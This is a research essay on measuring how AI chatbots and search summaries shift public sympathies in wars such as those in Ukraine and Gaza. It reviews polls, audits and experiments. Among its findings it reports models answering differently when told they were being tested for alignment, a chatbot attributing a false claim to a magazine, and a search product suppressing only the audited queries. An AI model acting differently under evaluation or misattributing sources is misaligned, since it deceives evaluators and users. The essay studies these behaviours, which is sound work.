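# Measuring the cumulative effect of AI intermediaries on public perception of foreign conflicts

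## AI intermediaries, sympathies in a war, and what a cumulative effect is

Most people know a foreign war only through other people's accounts of it. Newspapers and broadcasters supplied those accounts for most of the last century, and search engines and social media later passed on reports that others had written. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini instead write their own answers, as do search features that show an AI-written summary of several sources above the list of links. An AI intermediary is any chatbot or search feature that does this.

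Nobody has yet directly measured whether months or years of such answers change which side of a foreign war a population favours. The nearest attempt is a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, whose title gives the main result. Eight weeks is short for a war, though long for an experiment, and covert persuasion differs from the ordinary answers people get when they ask about the news. The rest of the evidence comes from studies that each measure one part of the process.

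### From a question to a sympathy

In early December 2026, Russia was pressing a winter offensive in Ukraine. *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026) reported the CIA director's view that Vladimir Putin might have to consider diplomatic options if Ukraine held out. Suppose an American sees the headline and asks a chatbot why the war has not ended.

The chatbot runs a search and retrieves a handful of pages, and its answer depends partly on whether those pages come from Kyiv, Moscow or Washington. It then writes two paragraphs, which may put one government's demands first and leave out the other side's dead. The reader comes away with a belief, perhaps that one government refused a ceasefire that the other had accepted. That belief may not change the reader's sympathies. Somebody who thinks both governments are equally corrupt can learn who refused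 the ceasefire and feel no warmer towards either.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, hundreds of users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether an AI-generated video of a bombed airport was real. According to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), Grok's answers varied, sometimes within minutes, from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tabulated more than 300 replies to the post with the video. Two people who asked Grok the same question may therefore have had different exposures, and a researcher who knows only that both "used Grok" cannot tell whether they did.

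### Four outcomes and the questions that measure them

Sympathy means which side of a conflict a person favours or feels for. Pollsters measure it separately from what people believe about the war, how much the war matters to them and what they want their government to do.

Surveys usually measure factual belief with a quiz question. In early 2024, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether more Palestinians or more Israelis had died in the war between Israel and Hamas. Fifty-two percent correctly answered Palestinians, 7% said Israelis, 7% said the numbers were about equal, and 34% were not sure. To measure importance, Pew asks how much a conflict matters to US national interests and to the respondent personally. It also asks how closely people follow the news, and 22% said they were following this war extremely or very closely.

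Gallup has asked its sympathy question every year since 2001. JNS's *Americans more sympathetic to Palestinians than Israelis for first time* (2026) gives the wording: with regard to the Middle East, "are your sympathies more with the Israelis or more with the Palestinians?" Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 41% chose the Palestinians and 36% the Israelis. The rest sympathised with both or neither, or had no opinion. In the same poll, 57% favoured an independent Palestinian state alongside Israel.

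Sympathies can shift while policy preferences barely change. A year earlier the Israelis had led in sympathy by 46% to 33%, so the balance moved by 18 points in twelve months, while support for a Palestinian state rose only from 55% to 57%. A researcher who asked only the policy question would have missed nearly all of the change. Policy preferences also depend on more than sympathy for the victims. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracín found that casualty coverage evoked empathy and raised support for American involvement, but only when the victims came from an allied country (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Coverage of civilian casualties in allied countries boosts support for U.S. involvement*).

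Gallup's format does not register a move from mild to strong sympathy for the same side. A researcher who wants to detect small shifts would do better with a scale, for instance from 0 (entirely with side A) to 100 (entirely with side B).

### The target quantity

The cumulative effect is the total change in sympathies after many exposures, compared with what those sympathies would have been without the AI intermediary. For one person, it is the difference between two versions of the same period. In one version, the person uses AI as he or she actually did. In the other, the same war runs its course, but the person turns to a counterfactual source, meaning whatever he or she would have read or watched if the AI intermediary had not been there. The population's effect is the average of these differences:

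Cumulative effect = (1/N) × Σ [ Yᵢ(AIᵢ) − Yᵢ(Cᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of people, and Σ means adding up the bracket for every person i. Yᵢ(AIᵢ) is that person's sympathy at the end of the period, given their actual history of AI use, and Yᵢ(Cᵢ) is the sympathy the same person would have had with the counterfactual source. A survey can measure the first term, but nobody can observe the second for the same person over the same months. Every research design in this field is a way of estimating that second term.

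The size and even the direction of the effect depend on what C is. In the invented example below, someone stands at 58 on the scale after a year of asking a chatbot about a war.

| Counterfactual source | Sympathy after a year with that source | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper | 55 | +3 |
| A search page with links | 60 | −2 |
| A social media feed | 70 | −12 |
| No news of the war | 50 | +8 |

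The chatbot's answers are identical in all four rows. Someone worried about AI pushing people towards side B would find support in the first row, and someone who thinks chatbots moderate the influence of social media would find it in the third.

For many Americans, a search engine is a plausible alternative to a chatbot. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested how AI tools and search engines handled false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots avoided spreading the falsehoods better than search engines did, while AI summaries fared worse. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore end up with fewer false beliefs about a war.

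Experimenters choose a counterfactual even when they don't discuss it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than a control group that saw none. That comparison isolates the effect of adding a summary, but it doesn't show how those people's attitudes would have differed if they had read a newspaper instead.

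People sometimes use chatbots to supplement other news sources, not replace them. Across 45 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask them follow-up questions, the most common use reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Many of these people have presumably just read or watched a report, so the right comparison is seeing the same report without the chatbot conversation afterwards.

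Two further properties determine whether small effects grow into a large one. Persistence is how much of one exposure's effect remains after a given time. Accumulation is whether a further exposure adds to the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a reader gets one answer a week, each answer shifts their view by one more point, and 80% of any shift survives to the next week. The total shift approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five points. If only 20% survives, the limit is 1.25 points. If later answers only restore the effect of the first, the total never exceeds one point.

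### How many people these tools reach

The cumulative effect is an average over the population, so people who never see an AI answer contribute nothing to it, apart from what they pick up from others. The effect on a country therefore depends heavily on what share of its people see AI answers.

The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, based its Digital News Report on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people named AI as their main source of news. Chatbots were used for news by 17% of the youngest age group and 5% of the oldest, so the people who choose these tools differ from those who do not. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while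 65% never do.

AI summaries reach far more people, without people having to look for them. In August 2026, 77% of American adults said they saw them in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that part of the increase may come from people noticing the summaries more. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 whether they ever read the summaries, a smaller share, 60%, said they did (Pew Research Center, 2026, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*).

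None of these figures counts questions about wars. The conversation records in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show that people do discuss war and diplomacy with chatbots, but most of the political use there is practical help with information, writing and documents. Google withholds its AI Overviews from some news queries. The Reuters Institute found that British searches for the latest news on the Iran war brought up original reporting, while more contextual searches produced an AI summary. Questions about how a war began or what each side wants arguably shape people's sympathies more than the latest news does, so Google's restriction may not cover the more important searches.

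An AI intermediary's reach matters as much as its persuasive force. If chatbots moved the 15% of Americans who use them for news by four points on the 100-point scale, the national average would move by 0.6 points. AI summaries would have the same effect if they moved the 60% who read them by one point. A shift that small would be very hard to detect in an ordinary poll. Even the five-point gap in sympathies that Gallup found in February 2026, when it interviewed 1,001 adults, could have been due to chance.

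### Changes that an average can hide

A population's views could change in three ways. The average could shift, people could converge on one view, or groups could move apart. If half the people in a country stood at 40 on the scale and half at 60, the average would be 50. It would stay at 50 if AI intermediaries drew everyone to 50 or drove the two halves out to 30 and 70, so the formula above would return zero in both cases.

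The standard deviation (SD) would show the difference. It measures roughly how far a typical person's answer is from the average. In the imaginary country, it starts at 10 points, falls to 0 if everyone converges, and rises to 20 if the halves move apart. When answers follow a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. Researchers also use the SD as a common unit for effects measured on different scales. If answers have an SD of 25 points, a five-point shift is an effect of 0.2 SD.

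Real polls show the same kind of pattern. According to Gallup, American support for a Palestinian state was almost the same in 2023 (55%) and 2026 (57%), but over those years support among Republicans fell from 43% to 26%, recovered to 41% and fell again to 33%.

The effects of AI intermediaries are likely to differ by language, because a chatbot may draw on different sources when people write to it in different languages. In *Paying Not to Know*, Levy, Shayo and Yanay (2025) documented how much two such publics already disagreed in the spring of 2024. Almost all of their Jordanian respondents agreed that Israeli strikes had killed thousands of children in Gaza, but only 11% said that Hamas had attacked unarmed Israeli civilians. Among Israeli Jews, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Over the war's first year, 4% to 6% of top headlines on major Israeli and Arab news sites mentioned civilian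 casualties on the other side, while 24% mentioned those on their own.

A chatbot that answered Hebrew questions from Hebrew news and Arabic questions from Arabic news would maintain that gap and might widen it, while one that used the same pool of reports for both could narrow it. Researchers have to sample both publics and report the results for each separately to tell which is happening.

### Why an effect is different from a bias

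Suppose an American who leans towards Israel believes the war in Gaza has killed about as many Israelis as Palestinians. They ask a chatbot and learn that by late September 2025 the war had killed over 66,000 Palestinians and over 1,900 Israelis (figures from Levy and colleagues). The answer is correct. If the reader now sympathises more with the Palestinians, the chatbot has had an effect without being biased. If a newspaper would have supplied the same figures that week, the chatbot's contribution to the cumulative effect is zero, even though its answer changed the reader's mind. A biased answer can also have no effect. Auditors put set questions to AI systems and score the answers without measuring users, so they may find a slant that readers distrust and ignore.

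Knowledge of casualty figures is associated with sympathies. Among Americans who knew that more Palestinians had died, Pew Research Center found that 61% had a favourable opinion of the Palestinian people and 36% an unfavourable one. Among those who did not know, 39% had a favourable opinion and 47% an unfavourable one. Pew warns against inferring cause from such associations. Knowing the toll may change a person's sympathies, but people who already sympathise with one side may also follow the war more closely and learn the toll that way.

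Random assignment removes this ambiguity by letting chance decide who reads what. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party, prior sympathies and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the assigned reading caused the difference.

Levy and colleagues ran such an experiment, randomly offering participants an article about Israeli victims, Gazan victims or victims of a natural disaster in China. They also randomised the price of reading it, which for most people was either zero or prohibitive. Among Israelis, the article about Gazan victims raised the share who felt sorry for the suffering of Gazans by seven percentage points, from a baseline of 30%. This is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. A yes-or-no answer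 with a 30% baseline has an SD of about 46 points, so the effect is roughly 0.15 SD. The effects were not significantly smaller among people who would rather have avoided the article. This matters because AI intermediaries can show a fact to people who would never have clicked on the headline.

Peace Science Digest's *Casualty Inequity, Politics, and Public Support for Israel* summarises an earlier experiment by Leep and Coen that supports the same conclusion. Americans who read about the lopsided civilian death toll of the 2014 Gaza conflict became less supportive of Israel, though this was a single study with 584 participants.

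Both experiments used fixed texts. A conversation is harder to assign, because the user writes part of it. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The chatbot will respond differently to each of them. Random assignment still shows the effect of being sent to that chatbot, but estimating the effect of what the chatbot then wrote requires further assumptions.

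To estimate the target quantity in full, a researcher would have to assign thousands of people to spend a year with or without AI intermediaries. The group without them would still see AI summaries in search results unless the researcher blocked the summaries. They would also hear from friends and read journalists who had used chatbots, an indirect influence called spillover. If spillover moves the second group's views in the same direction as the first group's, the difference between the groups understates the effect of AI intermediaries on the population.

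## Audits of what AI systems say about wars

An audit is a sensible first step, even though it doesn't measure users, because it can show whether a larger study is likely to find an effect. If a chatbot's account of a war matches what its users would otherwise have read, their sympathies after a year of using it should be about the same as if they had read the newspaper instead. The chatbot could still have some effect, since it may reach people who avoid the news or present the same facts more persuasively, but that effect would probably be hard to detect.

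The relevant comparison is between an AI system's answers and the news its users would otherwise have followed. Most auditors compare something easier to collect, such as one chatbot's answers in two languages. This can show that the answers vary, but not how they differ from that news.

### One war in 112 languages

The audit covering the most languages is Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin wrote ten pairs of statements about the war, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement is that Western sanctions are an unjustified response to the war, and the pro-Ukrainian statement is that they are justified. Other pairs deal with NATO's expansion, Crimea and the terms of a lasting peace. Chupilkin machine-translated the statements into 112 languages. In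 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated their agreement with every statement ten times in every language, producing 67,200 scores in total.

Chupilkin then calculated a balance for each language:

Balance = mean agreement with pro-Russian statements − mean agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 to +100, and a negative balance means the model scored the pro-Ukrainian statements higher. A model that gave the pro-Russian statements an average of 15 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 85 would have a balance of −70, roughly what Chupilkin found in Ukrainian.

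| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Ukrainian and Sango are the two extremes, so the models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian. The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is large, but it doesn't show which way a chatbot would shift someone's views. State television's account is probably far more favourable to Moscow than −45, so a Russian speaker who switched from it to a chatbot could move towards Ukraine. A Russian speaker in Berlin who reads independent exile media might move the other way.

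Chupilkin also gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared it with three measures of opinion and policy. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The balance had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably, across 35 countries, and of 0.38 with failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes, across 183 countries. Its correlation with aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP was −0.71 across 41 donor countries, so countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give a larger share of GDP.

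These findings don't show that AI influenced anyone. The UN votes took place between March 2022 and February 2023, and Pew ran the opinion survey in spring 2024, so models that answered in September 2026 can't have caused either. More likely, the models learned from text in which people, governments and news outlets expressed their views. Chupilkin suggests this explanation but didn't trace any particular message through the training data, and the study had no human users.

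In smaller languages, a model may also give a middling score to a statement it only half understands. That would bring the two averages closer together and move the balance towards zero, which on this scale looks like a shift towards Russia. Chupilkin checked the translations only by machine, so some of the difference between Sango and Ukrainian could come from poor comprehension.

### Death tolls in Hebrew, Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish

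The language of a question can affect the facts in an answer as well as the opinions. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. For each strike, they gave the model the date and place and asked how many people had died, repeating the question 50 times in each side's language.

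GPT-3.5's death tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 11 or 12 points in each case. The strike was denied or a different event described in 50 answers in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and in 52 answers in Turkish but none in Kurdish. Several Turkish answers about strikes on Kurds described 13 Turkish captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed in a cave. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

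Steinert and Kazenwadel also compared the Arabic answers with Arabic news reports of the same strikes. The news reports agreed with the conflict database, while GPT-3.5's figures were significantly higher, apparently because the model mixed up individual strikes with deadlier or better-known ones. An Arabic speaker who asked GPT-3.5 instead of reading the news would therefore have got an exaggerated toll. The researchers had no Hebrew news archive, so they couldn't make the same comparison for the Hebrew answers.

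These figures are dated because GPT-3.5 answered from its training data, whereas current chatbots can search the web for information about a strike. Steinert and Kazenwadel found the same pattern when they asked GPT-4 about ten strikes from each conflict, but nobody appears to have repeated the full test on a model that searches the web.

When chatbots search the web, the problem becomes which sources they use. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in six languages in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. Over 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. If the same happens with questions about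 wars, Hindi speakers will get an account closer to the one English speakers get, and web search could make the differences between publics smaller than Chupilkin's scores suggest.

Less detailed audits of AI answers about the wars in Gaza and Iran suggest that differences remain. In *The Bias in the Machine*, Ram asked three chatbots about Gaza in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and Israel, and in English from the UK. The answers differed in the facts they gave, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. The chatbots also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions were circulating contested claims. Most of these comparisons changed both language and location, so it is hard to tell which one affected the answers.

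The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared AI answers in English and Persian about the 2026 war with Iran. It found that ChatGPT often gave clear answers in English and vaguer or softer ones in Persian. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok's replies to people who asked it to verify footage of the war also varied with the language and wording of the question. ASL19 reviewed examples rather than a random sample, so its findings don't show how often this happens.

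### From state media to answers

AI systems' answers differ between languages partly because governments control what many people write and read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence from training data to answers in six studies, five of them about China.

CulturaX is an open collection of web text that developers use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have missed most of the material.

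Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested whether the models had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated news. The researchers took 20-word phrases, gave the models the first ten words of each and asked for the rest. Commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

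In the third study, researchers further trained Llama 2, a small open model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics had a weaker effect.

The fourth study returned to commercial models and asked each question in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw both answers in the same language, judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time. An AI judge rated several models as also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The fifth study found the same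 tilt towards China's leaders with real users' questions. The sixth study covered 37 countries and found that models answering in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free.

Only the Llama experiment directly shows cause and effect, and it used a small model that is now old. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. But they repeated the memory test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country study on the newest models available at publication, and got the same results. Their questions were about governments and leaders, not wars. Even so, a reader who distrusts a state newspaper could read its version of a war in a chatbot's answer without recognising the source.

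### Swapping the countries

Comparisons between languages leave some doubt about translation. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by working in English and swapping the names of countries. For example, one version of a prompt describes Russia committing a possible war crime against Ukraine, and the other reverses the two countries but changes nothing else. The researchers asked seven open models to classify the act legally, rate its severity or defend one side.

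An AI judge then compared the two answers. It gave each pair 0 to 3 points in each of five categories, for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility, for a maximum of 15. The 5,600 pairs of prompts included controls with fictional countries and with countries that have no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls, with gaps of 0.50 to 2.11 points. Russia–Ukraine averaged 5.24 points, Israel–Palestine 4.85 and Iran–Israel 4.56, compared with 3.13 for Greece–Turkey.

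Much of each score reflects ordinary inconsistency, since the answers differed substantially even when the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening sentence. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to this difference for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 points for the controls. Without the rewording test, an auditor would have mistaken much of the inconsistency for bias.

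The total also ignores direction. A model that favoured Russia in half the scenarios and Ukraine in the other half would score highly, yet its users' average sympathies might not change. To study sympathies, researchers need a score that records which side each answer favours. They would also need to test the commercial chatbots that most people use.

### Chatbots, search engines and false stories

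The NPR and NewsGuard test is one of the few audits to include a counterfactual source. In mid-July 2026, the researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, and collected AI summaries from three of the engines.

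Huo reports that the chatbots did better than the search engines and debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries did worse than the search engines overall, though Google's debunked most of the stories while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

The rules for this comparison favored search engines. A results page passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even though a user might click on a different one. The chatbots' advantage may therefore be larger in practice than in the test.

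Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The point about normal use is a strong objection to using the results to measure exposure. The researchers chose stories they knew to be false, and half of their questions assumed the stories were true. Somebody who asks how a war started may never encounter one of these stories, so the failure rates don't measure the slant of ordinary answers. The objection is weaker against comparisons between products, because the researchers asked each one the same questions. With only 15 stories, however, small differences between products could easily be due to chance.

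### What summarizing does to a report

A summary can favour one side without inventing anything. Suppose a news report gives three accounts of an airstrike. The health ministry says it killed 40 people, the army says it hit a command post, and residents say there were no fighters in the building. An AI summary might read: "A strike on a command post killed 40 people." This summary omits the residents' account, presents two disputed claims as facts, and mentions the army's justification before the deaths.

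In the largest audit, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the researchers couldn't verify from the article, often background that the AI had added. Accuracy varied little across topics, which included the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

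Tone changed more than accuracy. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2% of those that didn't. They reduced fear in 21% of fearful articles but also added it to 12% of the others. A calmer account of the same deaths might evoke less empathy.

Xia and colleagues also found that about 31% of ideologically slanted articles received more neutral summaries, while neutral articles rarely received slanted ones. However, they measured slant on the American left–right scale and towards the two main parties. An article can be neutral between Democrats and Republicans and still favour Israel or Iran, so their results don't show whether summaries make coverage of a war more balanced between the two sides.

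Huo cites Washington University in St. Louis research that found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. In the NPR test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

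Where a fact appears in the original report can also affect whether a summary includes it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the older models it tested tended to favour material from the start of a text. Most of them also changed the framing in about 15% of summaries, for example from neutral to negative. In summaries of news interviews, shifts from negative to neutral were about as common as the reverse, so they might partly cancel out over many articles.

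Omission is the hardest of these changes to measure. Xia and colleagues checked each sentence of a summary against the article, but this method can't detect facts that the summary leaves out. To find those, an auditor would have to list the main facts in the article, such as each side's casualties and stated reasons, and count how many appear in the summary. Even then, the audit would describe only the text, and experiments would be needed to test whether summaries affect readers' attitudes.

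### A weekly audit as a measure of exposure

People can tell a survey roughly how often they asked a chatbot about a war, but they can't report how far its answers leaned. Researchers could supply that figure by repeating an audit every week and combining it with records of use. For one person in one week:

Exposure = Σ [ nₖ × (Sₖ − S꜀) ]

Here nₖ is the number of answers about the war that the person saw from AI tool k, Sₖ is the average slant of that tool's answers that week, and S꜀ is the slant of the person's counterfactual source. Suppose a chatbot's answers average −50 on a scale like Chupilkin's, and someone who would otherwise read a newspaper at −40 sees three of them. That person's exposure is 3 × (−10) = −30. For someone who would otherwise watch a channel at −60, the exposure is +30. The formula assumes that the third answer matters as much as the first, which experiments with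 repeated exposure can test.

To calculate it, researchers would have to score the chatbots, search results and main news outlets in the same way each week. Repeating a fixed set of questions word for word would show when the systems change. Researchers would also need a second set of questions, updated as the war develops. Suzgun and colleagues showed that such updating is practical by generating 150 new questions a day from the latest BBC reports. Waight and colleagues took some of their questions from records of real ChatGPT conversations, which would be a better guide to what people ask.

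An audit needs more than one answer per question because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh et al., 2024) tested three chatbots on Russian disinformation about Ukraine and found that repeating a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53% of prompts. Averaging repeated answers reduces this noise. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of 25 answers has a standard error of 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points.

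Model updates are harder to account for. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily for more than 100 days and found gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched no known update. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the actions of US presidents twice a day for 30 days. Three changes to the services shifted the scores with little or no sign on the screen.

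A temporary change altered Claude Sonnet 5's answers on 18–21 and 23–24 September 2026. A weekly audit run on Tuesdays would have missed it, because it lapsed on Tuesday the 22nd, while one run on Mondays would have recorded the altered answers as normal for the whole week. Users received these answers too, so such a change belongs in the measure of exposure, but researchers need a few short checks between the main weekly rounds to determine when it started and stopped.

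Vasilyev found that, for most of the configurations, switching chatbots changed a score more than waiting 25 days did. If the same holds for questions about wars, surveys need to record which chatbot people use rather than rely on an average across all chatbots.

Chatbots personalize their answers, so the answers recorded in an audit can differ from those users get. Auditors usually start a fresh chat and keep the location and browser constant, whereas a real user may have a long history with the chatbot. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* reports a study in which ChatGPT framed Israel's conduct in Gaza differently for users in Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. The study came from Whitebox, a company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers, so its findings need independent confirmation. Abboud and colleagues found that stating a user's nationality often changed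 the answer, though on balance the answers favoured the user's own country only slightly. Researchers could measure the effect of personalization by comparing standard audits with real conversations shared by volunteers.

Auditors may also test a different product from the one most people use. Many, including Chupilkin, use developer interfaces (APIs) because these are easier to automate than the public apps. When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact did this in a test that included claims about wars, Google replied that they had used outdated models through a channel that doesn't represent how most people use AI.

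Invented questions can distort the results in either direction. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% on well-formed questions to 19–70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. People who already favour one side may ask more loaded questions than an auditor would, and so get different answers. Auditors also need to keep some of their fixed questions secret, or the scores may improve while ordinary answers stay the same. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

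Agreement scores may not match what a chatbot writes when someone asks an open question. Vasilyev cites earlier research in which models took different political positions when they could answer freely. Small changes to a forced choice can also change a model's answers. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked older models to choose between British and American accounts of historical disputes. When the researchers labelled each account with its country, the share of answers in which one model called the two equally correct rose from 9% to 73%.

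Models may also answer differently when a question looks like a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war. Adding a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. A bank of 20 statements about Ukraine is a less explicit sign of a test, but it doesn't look much like an ordinary user's question either. Before using agreement scores to measure exposure, researchers should have people rate a sample of ordinary answers for slant and check that the ratings correlate with the scores.

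## Experiments with search rankings and AI summaries

An audit can show that a summary leans towards one side of a war. To find out whether this changes readers' sympathies, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a page and then ask their opinions. They were doing this with search results about a decade before AI summaries appeared above the links. The experiments dealt mostly with elections, health questions and episodes from American history, so applying their results to a foreign war requires some extrapolation.

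### Changing the order of search results

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that undecided voters moved towards whichever candidate the top search results favoured. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

For their American experiments, they built a mock search engine and stocked it with 30 real web pages about Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard ran against Tony Abbott. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated them both and said whom they would vote for. They then searched for up to 15 minutes and answered the same questions again.

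All participants could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Epstein and Robertson ran three such experiments in San Diego with 102 people each, then one online with 2,100 people from all 50 states. In the online version they disguised the bias by moving one opposing page up to third place, and 91% of the people who saw a biased order showed no sign of noticing. They also tested 2,150 Indian voters during the 2014 general election. That experiment covered the three main candidates and had no control group.

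They reported the results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x

Here x is the number of people in the biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. If support rises from 50 people in 100 to 60, the VMP is 20%, because it divides the ten new supporters by the original 50. A poll would show a rise of 10 percentage points, because it divides them by all 100 people.

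| Experiment | Supporters before | Supporters after | People in biased groups | VMP | Rise in a poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first experiment | 31 | 46 | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 points |
| United States, online | 701 | 961 | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| India | 728 | 805 | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |

There is a case for using the VMP, because Epstein and Robertson wanted to know how large a lead a search engine could overturn, and in an even two-way race a VMP of 20% turns a tie into a 20-point lead. However, they also described the VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, and in this example that proportion is only 10%.

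The figures that journalists usually quote are higher still. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig traces the claim of "20% or more" to the Indian experiment. Epstein and Robertson recalculated the result after removing the 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, arguing that a search engine could learn not to show such people biased results. This raised the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. Another popular figure, 80%, is the VMP for moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups the researchers examined in the American online experiment. Checking enough small subgroups will produce a few large numbers by chance. Zweig estimates that the biased order in India moved 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

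Zweig also objects that the VMP does not account for the control group. In the American online experiment, the control group drifted six points towards Gillard, perhaps because the case for her in the pages was stronger. With this drift subtracted, the biased order raised support for Gillard by about 18 points and for Abbott by about 19, so the average effect hardly changes. The American effect was large even when measured in ordinary percentage points instead of the VMP.

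### Why the effect was smaller in India

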